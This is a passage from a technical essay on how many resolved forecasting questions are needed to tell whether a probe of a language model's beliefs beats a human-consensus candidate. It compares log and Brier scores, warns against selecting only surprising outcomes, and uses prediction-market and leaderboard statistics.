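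A model that has read what people think about a question could use that in forming its own view, so it isn't absurd to hope for calibration given both forecasts. The probe that reads off this view is more likely to break that calibration. Suppose the model has the true chance but the probe adds a random error, typically of 0.05, while the consensus candidate is typically off by 0.10. If the errors are unrelated, the mean squared gap between the candidates is 0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, but the better candidate's edge is 0.0100 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. Noise in the probe widens the gap and shrinks the edge, so anyone who uses the mean squared gap to predict the edge will be too optimistic.

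### Log score or Brier score

If one of the two candidates has exactly the right probabilities, the best way to tell which is to compare their total log scores. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about tests that choose between two fully specified hypotheses. Suppose we allow a 5% chance of choosing the model-belief candidate when the consensus candidate is right. Of all the tests that meet this limit, the likelihood ratio test has the greatest statistical power, meaning the best chance of choosing the model-belief candidate when it is right. This test chooses the model-belief candidate if its total lead in log score exceeds a threshold, and no test based on the Brier score can have greater power.

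In practice, people usually use the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by an estimate of its standard error. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that with the log score this test has the same form as the optimal test, except that its threshold comes from the data. In their simulations, the Diebold–Mariano test's power was close to the theoretical maximum in most cases.

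How much information the Brier score loses compared with the log score depends on the mix of questions. If every question has the same b and the same p, both totals depend only on how many questions resolved yes, so they contain the same information. When the questions differ, the Brier score gives a gap of 0.05 the same weight wherever it occurs, while the log score gives it more weight near 0 or 1, where the outcome is less noisy. Suppose half the questions have forecasts of 0.50 and 0.55, the other half have 0.90 and 0.95, and the higher forecast is always the true probability. A test based on the Brier score then needs about one and a half times as many questions as one based on the log score.

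The loss can be far worse with other kinds of forecast. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) built 19 types of error into forecasts of many numerical quantities at once, adjusted each error until the log score detected it 80% of the time, and then tried several other proper scores. When the forecast ignored correlations among the quantities, the widely used continuous ranked probability score detected the error only 8 or 9% of the time, hardly more than the 5% false-alarm rate. That score evaluates each quantity separately, so it is bound to have trouble with correlations, a difficulty that yes/no questions don't raise. But for yes/no questions too, properness guarantees the right ranking only on average, not within any given number of outcomes.

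The argument for the log score also weakens if neither candidate is exactly right. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 numbers from a distribution in which very large values were fairly common. One forecast made such values too rare, and the other was an equal mixture of that forecast and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast under any proper score. This time the continuous ranked probability score, which averages Brier scores over every possible threshold, identified it more often than the log score did.

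A practical objection to the log score is that one extreme miss can dominate the total. Suppose the model-belief candidate gives 0.9999 to an event, the consensus candidate gives 0.90, and the event doesn't happen. The model-belief candidate loses 10 bits relative to its rival. If its average gain per question is normally that of forecasting 0.75 against 0.70 when the true probability is 0.75, it needs about 1,100 questions to recover. Under the Brier score it loses 0.19 and needs about 75. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that a failed forecast of exactly 1 gets an infinite log score, which no number of later questions can make up. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* reports that human forecasts of 0 and 1 are "not uncommon" on Good Judgment Open and would need adjusting before anyone could use the log score. The confidence term in CCS also pushes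 probes towards 0 and 1.

The log score also penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. If the true chance is 0.80, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.90 have the same expected Brier score, but the log score adds an expected penalty of 0.037 bits to the first and 0.064 bits to the second. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, of two forecasts equally far from the true chance, the log score always gives a better expected score to the one closer to 0.5.

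The two scores can therefore rank the candidates differently. In the earlier example, where the true chance was 0.90, the log score favoured the consensus candidate's 0.70, but the Brier score favours the model-belief candidate's 0.99 by 0.032. Both results are valid because the scores measure distance from the truth differently. The Brier score is more likely to identify a basically sound view that the probe exaggerates. It seems sensible to calculate both scores, decide in advance which one counts, and look at the most extreme forecasts if the scores favour different candidates.

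### Rare events

The Brier score's mild penalty for extreme forecasts becomes a weakness when events are rare. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecast of 0 has a smaller expected Brier penalty than a forecast of 3%, even though the first rules out something that can happen. *The problem with the Brier score* uses examples like this to argue that the score encourages people to predict very small or zero probabilities.

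Serafini and colleagues calculated how often each score would identify the better of two forecasts of rare earthquakes. One forecast gave each of 10,000 map cells a probability of 0.001, and the other gave each cell a third of that. They chose a forecast only if the 95% confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero.

| True forecast | Score | Picks the true forecast | Picks the wrong one | No preference |
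|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| 0.001 | Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| 0.00033 | Log | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.00033 | Brier | 15% | 0% | 85% |

Ten thousand outcomes were usually too few to distinguish two forecasts that differed by a factor of three. The first forecast implies about ten active cells and the second about three, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. The log score did better in the first case because it ranked the higher forecast first when at least 12 cells were active, while the Brier score did so only when at least 13 were. Since the probabilities were the same in every cell, this threshold was the only difference between the two scores.

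For a more realistic map of Italy, with a different probability in each of 8,993 cells, Serafini and colleagues tried the usual shortcut of treating the average score difference as normally distributed. The resulting 95% intervals for the log score contained the true difference 88 to 96% of the time. The intervals for the Brier score were too narrow for some rivals and too wide for others, because a few rare events determined most of the result, and Serafini and colleagues concluded that the shortcut wasn't usable there. A set of questions about wars, coups and market crashes could have the same problem, because nearly all of them resolve no.

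### The trap in keeping only the surprises

Serafini and colleagues chose 0.001 for one of their examples because seismologists had estimated about that chance of a strong earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. The earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, although the scientists were later acquitted. A forecast of 0.001 can be correct even when a disaster follows, so judging it requires also looking at the many times when nothing happened.

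If people evaluate forecasts only after something extreme has happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. To demonstrate it, they simulated 10,000 numbers, each from a bell curve with its own centre. A perfect forecaster knew the centre for each number, and an "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. Over all the numbers, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist had 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of the numbers, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. The ranking also reversed under the log score.

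The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters changed over time predicted both best. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth or the highest inflation, it did worse than the simple baseline model. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models even appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

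Comparing truth candidates only on famous consensus failures can favor the worse candidate. This selection is especially tempting here because a rival can make its largest gains where the consensus was confident and wrong. Suppose the consensus candidate gives a probability of 0.90 to each of 1,000 questions, and exactly 900 resolve yes. On the 100 that resolve no, a contrarian that gives every question a probability of 0 gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the consensus candidate gets 0.81. On all 1,000 questions, the contrarian scores 0.90 and the consensus candidate scores 0.09.

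A milder filter has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose we keep all 100 surprises and a random 100 of the other questions. A candidate that gives 0.50 to everything now scores 0.25, against 0.41 for the consensus candidate, although the consensus candidate has the true chance every time. In general, if a filter keeps a share w₁ of the yes answers and a share w₀ of the no answers, the forecast with the best expected score on the remaining questions is

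w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

which equals q only if the two shares are the same (or the answer was certain anyway). Any proper score stops being proper under a filter like this. The filter doesn't have to be deliberate, either. People remember surprising events and write about them more, so a list of questions put together from memory or from news coverage will probably contain too many of them.

Selecting questions by their forecasts doesn't bias the comparison, because both probabilities are set before the question resolves. One could keep every question on which the candidates disagree, or every question to which the consensus candidate gave at least 0.95 and the model-belief candidate less than 0.80. On each of these, the expected score difference is still (b − q)² − (p − q)², so a candidate can't improve its expected score by departing from the true chance. But every selected question has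 to stay in the comparison after it resolves, including those on which the consensus was right.

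## How many resolved questions are needed

The false-alarm rate is the chance of concluding that one candidate is better when the two are equally good. Statistical power is the chance of identifying the better candidate when there is one. The calculations below use the conventional false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%.

More questions increase power because luck averages out. The expected lead per question stays the same, while the standard error of the measured lead, the typical size of its random part, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. The threshold for announcing a winner is a lead of 1.645 standard errors, which luck alone exceeds 5% of the time. For the better candidate to pass this threshold 80% of the time, its expected lead must be 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.487 in total. The square of 2.487, 6.18, appears in most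 of the formulas below.

These figures are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the rival is better than the consensus candidate. This requires knowing which candidate is which, but comparing both with published human forecasts should usually show that before any question resolves. If it doesn't, the test has to allow for either candidate winning. Splitting the 5% false-alarm rate between the two directions raises 6.18 to 7.85, so a two-sided test needs 27% more questions. A much stricter one-sided test, with one false alarm in a thousand and 95% power, needs about 3.6 times as many questions as the original one-sided test.

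### Candidates that answer only yes or no

Suppose each candidate answers only yes or no. When they agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements can show which is better. The sign test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If neither candidate is better, the rival should win about half of them, and we can calculate the probability that a fair coin would give the rival at least as many wins as it got.

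A rival that is never wrong wins every disagreement. A fair coin lands heads four times in a row 6.25% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, and five times in a row 3.1% of the time, so five disagreements are enough. If the candidates disagree on a share f of the questions, finding five disagreements takes 5/f questions on average, which is about 170 when f is 3% and 1,000 when f is 0.5%.

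These are averages, so a batch of 5/f questions will contain fewer than five disagreements 44% of the time. A batch needs about 6.7/f questions to have an 80% chance of containing at least five. But we can see where the candidates disagree before any answers are known, so it is easier to keep adding questions until there are five disagreements.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, makes the same comparison. It ignores the questions that both candidates got right or both got wrong, and compares how many each candidate alone got right. The usual version squares the difference between these two counts, divides by their sum and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. This approximation is poor when the candidates differ on only a few questions. If they differ on five and the rival is right on all of them, it gives a one-sided probability of 1.3%, while the sign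 test, which is the exact version of McNemar's test, gives the correct 3.1%.

When the rival sometimes loses, the count rises quickly. The table gives the smallest number of disagreements with at least 80% power.

| Rival's share of disagreements won | Disagreements | Wins it must have | Questions if f = 3% | Questions if f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 170 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 270 | 1,600 |
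| 70% | 37 | 24 | 1,230 | 7,400 |
| 60% | 158 | 90 | 5,270 | 31,600 |

The top row is realistic if the rival knows the answers, for example because the questions are about facts that people have got wrong. It is much less realistic for future events, because even a forecaster that knows the true chance of every event will often be on the wrong side of 50%. Two candidates with similar probabilities also disagree mainly on questions where both probabilities are near 50%, and there the better one is right only slightly more than half the time.

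Suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two candidates always differ by 0.05, and the model-belief candidate gives the true probability. Their forecasts then fall on opposite sides of 50% on one question in twenty. On those questions the model-belief candidate is right 52.5% of the time, so the sign test needs about 2,500 disagreements, or 49,000 questions. A test that uses the probabilities needs about 1,650 questions. Planning a test therefore requires knowing both how often the candidates disagree and how often the rival would be right when they do.

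### Candidates that give probabilities

When the candidates give probabilities, we can use the difference between their Brier scores. If the model-belief candidate is calibrated given both forecasts, its expected lead per question is the mean squared gap, D. The variance of the lead on one question is 4q(1 − q)(p − b)², as the comparison of scores established. To average this over the questions, let

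v = sum of q(1 − q)(p − b)² / sum of (p − b)²

This is an average of q(1 − q) that gives more weight to questions with larger gaps. The average variance is then 4vD, and the standard error of the average lead after n questions is √(4vD/n). Setting the expected lead D equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 6.18 × 4v/D

Halving every gap divides D by four, so the test needs four times as many questions. Because q(1 − q) is at most 0.25, the test never needs more than 6.18/D questions.

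If every question were like the ceasefire question, with forecasts of 0.60 and 0.75 and a true chance of 0.75, D would be 0.0225 and v would be 0.1875, so the test would need 206 questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the candidates gave the same probability on 950 and differed by 0.20 on the other 50. That mixture has D = 0.002 and v = 0.24, so the test needs about 2,970 questions, and the candidates would differ on only about 150 of them. With the original 1,000 questions, the test would have a power of 42%.

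We can calculate v, like D, before the questions resolve. If we assume that the model-belief candidate has the true chances, we can use p in place of q and work out how many questions we need. Serafini and colleagues recommend checks of this kind before looking at any observations, to see whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. A simulation also works, and doesn't rely on the normal approximation. We draw thousands of sets of outcomes from the model-belief candidate's probabilities, run the planned test on each, and count how often it finds the difference.

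If the model-belief candidate isn't calibrated given both forecasts, its edge differs from D, and the general version is

n = 6.18 × 4vD/edge²

If the truth lies three quarters of the way from the consensus probability to the model-belief probability on every question, the edge is half of D and the number of questions needed is four times as large. At 60% of the way, it is 25 times as large. In the earlier noisy-probe example, D was 0.0125 and the edge was 0.0075. With v = 0.2, the simple formula gives about 400 questions and the general one about 1,100.

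MacKay gives some idea of how luck compares with skill in a real tournament. If an event has a true chance of 0.50, a forecaster who gives it 0.60 has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than that of someone who knows the true chance. Over 100 such questions, the worse forecaster still comes out ahead about 16% of the time, and over 400 questions about 2% of the time. For two forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, MacKay suggests treating a lead of more than 0.02 after 100 questions as convincing. A forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would expect a lead of only 0.01, so most of the time even that forecaster would fail to convince anyone. (MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.)

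### Choosing between two candidates

The formula so far is for showing that one candidate is better than the other, which requires ruling out that they are equally good. They would be equally good if, for instance, the truth were halfway between them on every question.

If we are willing to assume that one of the two candidates has the right probabilities, we only have to choose which. The expected lead of the model-belief candidate is +D if its probabilities are right and −D if the consensus candidate's are. These two values are 2D apart, while the possibilities in the previous calculation, D and zero, were only D apart. The noise is about the same. Twice the separation allows the standard error to be twice as large, so a quarter of the questions will do:

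n = 6.18 × v/D

For questions like the ceasefire, that is about 52 instead of 206.

If the questions are all alike and the gaps are small, the smaller count provides an expected 4.5 bits of evidence for the candidate with the right probabilities, or odds of about 22:1. The larger count provides an expected 17.8 bits, or odds of more than 200,000:1. Someone who was certain from the start that one of the candidates was exactly right would have no reason to collect that many resolved questions.

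But few people could be sure of that. In the smaller test, the model-belief candidate wins if it leads by more than about 0.4 standard errors. If the truth is halfway between the candidates on every question, neither is better, but the model-belief candidate still wins 34% of the time. If the truth is only a quarter of the way from the consensus probability to the model-belief probability, the consensus candidate is the better forecaster, but the model-belief candidate still wins 15% of the time. In the larger test, that happens about 0.2% of the time.

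The comparison that needs fewer resolved questions is legitimate when there is independent evidence that one of the candidates is calibrated given both forecasts. One might get this evidence by correcting both probes on an earlier set of resolved questions, then checking on another set that neither forecast could improve the better-calibrated one. The comparison is also reasonable when somebody has to choose one candidate for forecasting and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If the candidates are equally accurate, picking either does little harm.

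This second justification doesn't apply to finding out what the model itself represents as true. Two features can be equally accurate and still represent different things, and choosing the wrong one could matter a great deal on questions that people can't check. With raw probes, the truth is also likely to lie between the candidates, because a noisy probe will often depart too far from the consensus, so it is safer to plan for the larger count when using them.

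### From correlation to a number of questions

People often describe how similar two forecasters are by the correlation between their probabilities, r. If the consensus candidate is calibrated and the model-belief candidate is calibrated given both forecasts, we can convert this into a mean squared gap. The model-belief candidate's probability is then the consensus probability plus a correction that is uncorrelated with it. Its variance is therefore the variance of b plus D. The share of the variance that comes from b is r², which leaves

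D = (variance of p) × (1 − r²)

The table assumes that p has a standard deviation of 0.35, about what it would be if half the forecasts were 0.15 and half were 0.85. It also assumes v = 0.1.

| Correlation | Typical gap (root mean square) | Mean squared gap D | Questions to show that one is better | Questions to choose between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.153 | 0.0233 | 106 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 0.109 | 0.0119 | 207 | 52 |
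| 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.00244 | 1,010 | 250 |
| 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.000245 | 10,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.005 | 0.0000245 | 101,000 | 25,200 |

When the correlation r is close to 1, showing that one candidate is better takes roughly 10/(1 − r) questions, so each extra nine in r multiplies the count by about ten. The count is also proportional to v, and the table's value of 0.1 is fairly low. If the candidates differ mostly on uncertain questions, v could be 0.2 or more, which would at least double every count in the table.

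Correlations this high occur among forecasters. ForecastBench is a public benchmark that scores language models and people on questions about future events, some taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found 531 sets of the benchmark's published forecasts with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, and nine above 0.99. The correlation was 0.994 in one case that Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, had pointed out. If both the model and the market had been calibrated in the way the formula requires, it would have taken about 1,700 questions to show that the model was better, or 420 to choose between them.

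Many of those forecasters had seen a market price before answering, which would raise the correlation. Dominus cautions, though, that resembling a price doesn't prove copying. Two candidates inside one model have even more in common, because they come from the same training data and activations. No one seems to have measured their correlation on open questions, so it isn't clear which row of the table applies to them.

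Correlation can understate or overstate the difference between two candidates. It ignores exaggeration and constant shifts, so if the consensus candidate always moves the right probability a fifth of the way towards 0.50, the correlation is exactly 1 and the formula wrongly gives D = 0. The actual D is about 0.0049, and about 500 questions would show the difference. Two noisy probes for the same feature, each with an independent random error of typically 0.05, would have a correlation of about 0.98. The formula would then give about 500 questions, but neither probe is better, so no number of questions could show that one was. Anyone who has both sets of probabilities should calculate D from them directly and find out how much of the gap is noise, for instance by training each probe several times.

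### A check against simulated forecasters

The formula can be checked against a simulation that Nikos Bosse, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, ran for *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. He generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 questions, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perfect forecaster gave the true chance every time, and four others gave the true chance plus random noise. Bosse then used a paired test on the log scores to check for a difference between each noisy forecaster and the perfect one.

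Bosse added the noise to the log odds, log(q/(1 − q)), so it moved probabilities near 0 or 1 by fewer percentage points than those near 0.50. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the noisy forecaster was off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

For small noise of standard deviation s, this design has D = s²/30 and v = 0.21. The Brier formulas then give these results.

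| Noise in log odds | Mean squared gap D | Chance that the noisy forecaster leads after 50 questions | Questions to show that the perfect one is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 44% | 15,900 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 34% | 1,770 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 24% | 640 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 8% | 160 |

Bosse found that the noisy forecaster was ahead after 50 questions about 24% of the time at a noise level of 0.5 and about 8% of the time at a level of 1, which matches the table. He reports that with 100 questions, a fairly large difference was significant less than half the time. For a two-sided test with that many questions, the formula gives a power of 17% at a noise level of 0.5 and about 50% at a level of 1. The agreement is good, considering that he used the log score and the formula assumes small noise. At the lowest noise level, even his full 1,000 questions would have given a power of only about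 10%.

A comment on the post contains a simpler check. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 45% while the other always says 55%. The worse forecaster looks more accurate whenever more than half the events happen, which has a 24% chance with 51 events and an 8% chance with 201. The formula gives the same percentages with D = 0.01. It takes about 610 events to show that 45% is the better forecast.

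Another reader asked whether any test would have more power than the one Bosse used, and he couldn't think of one. If either all events have a 45% chance or all have a 55% chance, a likelihood ratio test can tell which with about 150 events. It needs fewer events because it assumes there are no other possibilities. Without that assumption, a different test probably wouldn't be much better than Bosse's at showing that one forecaster is better.

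The same reader wondered whether it mattered which forecaster was best if 100 questions couldn't separate them. Bosse replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points does matter. The reader's objection is reasonable for smaller differences if someone only wants a forecast. The objection is less convincing for truth candidates, because they could agree closely on questions that resolve and differ much more on questions that people can't check.

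### Why a fixed gap gives larger numbers

*Foresight Arena* proposes a benchmark in which AI systems forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It tabulates how many forecasts are needed to detect a given edge over the market price, using the same standard as here, a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392. Halving the edge therefore quadruples the count, whereas halving D in the formulas above only doubled it.

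This is because the table fixes the gap between the AI and the market at 0.15 and the true chance at 0.50 on every question, and changes only the edge. The noise then stays the same as the edge shrinks. If the forecaster is calibrated given both forecasts, its edge equals D, so a smaller edge comes from smaller gaps, which also reduce the noise.

| Edge | Forecasts if the gap is always 0.15 | Forecasts if the edge equals D |
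|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 124 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 309 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 618 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,237 |
| 0.001 | 139,000 | 6,180 |

The columns cross at an edge of 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. Below that, the fixed-gap column is for a forecaster that moves in the right direction on average, but too far. With an edge of 0.005, for example, the truth is on average 61% of the way from the market's probability to the forecaster's. Above 0.0225, the column is for a forecaster that doesn't move far enough. Such forecasters are possible, but the fixed-gap counts don't apply to a candidate that stays close to the consensus and is right about the small changes it makes.

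The simulated results in the same paper illustrate the difference. They come from artificial forecasters labelled with the names of language models, so they are not evidence about the real models. After about 350 questions, the best of these forecasters had an edge of 0.0049 over the market, with a standard error of 0.0036. *Foresight Arena* uses the fixed-gap formula to conclude that detecting edges of 0.003 to 0.008 takes 2,200 to 15,500 forecasts, and that ranking such forecasters confidently would take several years.

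A gap of 0.15 would have produced a standard error of about 0.008, more than twice the reported one, so the simulated forecaster must have stayed much closer to the market, with a typical gap of around 0.07. If its true edge was 0.0049, the reported standard error implies that about 1,170 forecasts would be enough, compared with about 5,800 from the fixed-gap formula. At seven questions per round, 1,170 forecasts would take 167 rounds, and according to the paper, 200 rounds should fit into a year.

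Under the paper's variance formula, the standard error is proportional to the gap between the forecast and the market, so bolder disagreement increases it. The paper also suggests that bolder disagreement would reduce the standard error, which contradicts this formula. Bolder disagreement still helps a calibrated forecaster, because the forecaster's edge grows with the square of the gap, faster than the standard error.

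### Lessons from model leaderboards

Leaderboards for language models raise the same question in its yes/no form, because every model answers the same benchmark questions and each answer is right or wrong. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions it would take to detect the gaps that two public leaderboards display. The standard was a two-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, and the formula was the usual one for McNemar's test:

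n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference in correctness on one question) / (difference in accuracy)²

On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons among five small open models had too few questions to tell the models apart. These included every comparison with a gap of 2 percentage points or less and none with a gap above 5 points. On the other leaderboard, MMLU-Pro, 12,032 questions were too few for four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten. These counts treat the questions as independent, and they rise when related questions are taken into account.

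Two pairs of neighbours on MMLU-Pro had gaps of almost the same size but needed very different numbers of questions.

| | Ranks 2 and 3 | Ranks 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 1.73 points | 1.88 points |
| Correlation between right answers | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Questions required | 778 | 5,786 |
| Share of questions on which only one model is right | about 3% | about 26% |
| Share of those won by the better model | about 79% | about 54% |

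The last two rows follow from Kotawala's figures. The models ranked 2 and 3 rarely differ, but when they do, the same one is usually right. The models ranked 5 and 6 differ far more often, and most of their differences cancel out. For a given difference in accuracy, a high correlation makes the comparison easier. High correlation makes truth candidates hard to tell apart only because candidates that nearly always agree can't differ much in accuracy.

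Kotawala also checked the formula on real data. For three pairs of models, he drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size from their actual answers and ran McNemar's test on each. The test detected the difference in 80 to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

A significant result doesn't mean that the test was large enough. On HellaSwag, a set of 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue, two models differed by 0.46 points. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 4.9% and the exact version gave 5.4%, so the difference was significant at the 5% level only under the approximate version. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed for a gap that small. If the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a new test of the same size would be significant only about half the time.

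Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that halves the required number. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and the correlation between their answers is 0.30. The correct number of shared questions is 1,028. According to Kotawala, a textbook formula and two widely used programs, G*Power and the pwr package for R, give 736 per model for an unpaired comparison. Multiplying 736 by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing gives only 515. Two other programs avoided the problem. The figure attributed to G*Power and pwr needs checking, because the standard formula for two separate groups gives about 1,470 per group, and 736 is the number for comparing a single group with a known rate.

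The shortcut is wrong because it allows for the noise in only one score, while the difference between two scores contains the noise of both. Kotawala proves that for close comparisons the shortcut gives almost exactly half the required sample size, so a test planned for 80% power would have only about 50%. The formulas for truth candidates avoid this error because they start from the variance of the paired difference. Anyone using a general-purpose calculator can check its answer by simulating the test at the recommended size and counting how often it detects the difference.

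## How often human consensus forecasts are wrong

The number of resolved questions a yes/no comparison needs depends largely on the disagreement rate f, the share of questions on which the two candidates give different answers. Nobody seems to have measured f for two features of one model, but human track records give some idea of how large it could be. If one candidate matches the human consensus and the other is always right, f equals the consensus's error rate, so that rate is a starting point for estimating f.

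### How often the favoured side loses

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of 70%. The favoured answer is the one priced above 50 cents. Jakobson's *Polymarket is Up to 94% Accurate In Predicting Outcomes* reports an analyst's finding that Polymarket was right 90% of the time a month ahead and 94% four hours ahead. US elections look easier to predict, since the highest-priced contract was generally right in 94 to 99% of 95 election events in *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student project from the Laidlaw Scholars Network.

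Hypermind, a site where people trade with play money, has a higher error rate. Its own report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), covers every market with a clean result from May 2014 to July 2026. A forecast counts as correct if the eventual outcome was the favourite for more than half of the market's life. By that standard, the forecasts were wrong in 15.9% of the 694 two-outcome markets. Most of Hypermind's questions are about elections and geopolitics, and many stay open for months or years.

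These rates depend heavily on what counts as a question. Suppose ten nominees for a prize each trade at 10 cents. Traders have no idea who will win, but "no" is the favoured side of all ten contracts and is right on nine of them.

The error rate on Kalshi can come out almost anywhere, depending on which contracts and prices are counted. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, keeping only those that had been open for at least 24 hours, with at least $1,000 of trading and a final gap of no more than 20 cents between buying and selling prices. They recorded daily prices over the last ten days, and in about two thirds of cases one side cost 90 cents or more. If prices were calibrated and spread evenly within each ten-cent range, the favoured side would lose about 12% of the time.

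Servan-Schreiber cites a much larger collection of 347,373 Kalshi markets, most of them short, recurring contracts designed to be close to a coin toss. Halfway through, 88% of these markets were priced between 45 and 50 cents, and 45.8% of those resolved yes. The favoured side therefore lost in at least 40% of the whole collection. A rival is unlikely to foresee many of those errors, so they are little help in estimating f.

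### From Brier scores to wrong answers

Track records often give an average Brier score instead of a share of wrong answers. For a calibrated forecaster, it is possible to convert one into a range for the other. If the favoured side of a question has a chance m of losing, the expected Brier score is m(1 − m). A forecaster with an average score of B that is equally sure of every answer is wrong on a share

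(1 − √(1 − 4B)) / 2

of the questions. A forecaster that is certain of some answers and gives 50% to the rest is wrong on a share 2B. Any other mixture falls between the two. Hypermind's two-outcome markets had an average Brier score of 0.125, which implies that between 15 and 25% were wrong, and the measured 15.9% is inside that range. (Servan-Schreiber reports 0.249, but with a version of the score that doubles every value for two outcomes.)

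The score also depends on when it is measured. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Metaculus users' combined forecast had an average score of 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 over the whole time questions were open, as of March 2023. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* found a score of only 0.025 for 7,661 markets. Calibrated markets can score that low only if most of their prices are already near 0 or 1.

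| Forecasts | Average Brier score | Share on the wrong side, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 7,661 markets (*Empirical calibration of Polymarket*) | 0.025 | 3–5% |
| Metaculus users, at resolution (*Exploring Metaculus community predictions*) | 0.092 | 10–18% |
| Superforecasters on ForecastBench (*Foresight Arena*) | 0.096 | 11–19% |
| General public on ForecastBench (*Foresight Arena*) | 0.121 | 14–24% |
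| Metaculus users, at all times (*Exploring Metaculus community predictions*) | 0.126 | 15–25% |
| Polymarket, 259 markets at their midpoint (Servan-Schreiber) | 0.165 | 21–33% |
| Kalshi, 183 markets at their midpoint (Servan-Schreiber) | 0.199 | 27–40% |

The last two rows come from an independent project that picked events of enough general interest to have close counterparts on other forecasting sites. The few sports markets in the sample raise both scores. Polymarket scored 0.252 on them and Kalshi 0.336, while forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

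ForecastBench probably has more easy questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses 498 ForecastBench questions and gives a representative example, which asks whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. A forecaster who answers "almost certainly not" to questions like that will get a good average score.

The larger Polymarket studies fall in the middle of the table. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, covers 188,509 markets that resolved between November 2022 and December 2025. It reports a Brier skill score of 0.398, meaning that the market's average Brier score was about 40% lower than the reference forecast's. The usual reference forecast assigns every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of questions that resolved yes. That forecast scored 0.216 on a sample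 of recent Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), so a comparable market score would be about 0.13. In the thesis, the skill score was highest for politics (0.565) and lowest for sports (0.264).

Scores from early in a question's life are more relevant to truth candidates than later scores, because a model's picture of informed opinion will lack the latest news.

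### When the consensus is at least 90% sure

On Kalshi, the strongest favourites lose less often than their prices imply. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If that loss rate applies to a 5-cent contract, it pays out about 2% of the time, so the 95-cent favourite on the other side loses about 2% of the time rather than the 5% its price implies. Applying a 2% loss rate to all favourites priced at 90 cents or more lowers the earlier estimate of how often favoured sides lose from 12% to about 10%.

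This pattern, in which people pay too much for long shots and too little for favourites, varies by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured it in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before closing, Le fitted the equation

log odds of yes = a + b × (log odds implied by the price)

Here b is the slope, not the consensus probability. If a is zero, the real odds are the market's odds raised to the power b. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The last column below uses Le's slopes for Kalshi and assumes a is zero, so its figures are approximate.

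| Kalshi contracts | Slope | Chance that a 90-cent favourite loses |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, two days to a week before closing | 1.83 | 2% |
| Sports, 12 to 24 hours before closing | 1.05 | 9% |
| Finance, one to two days before closing | 0.82 | 14% |
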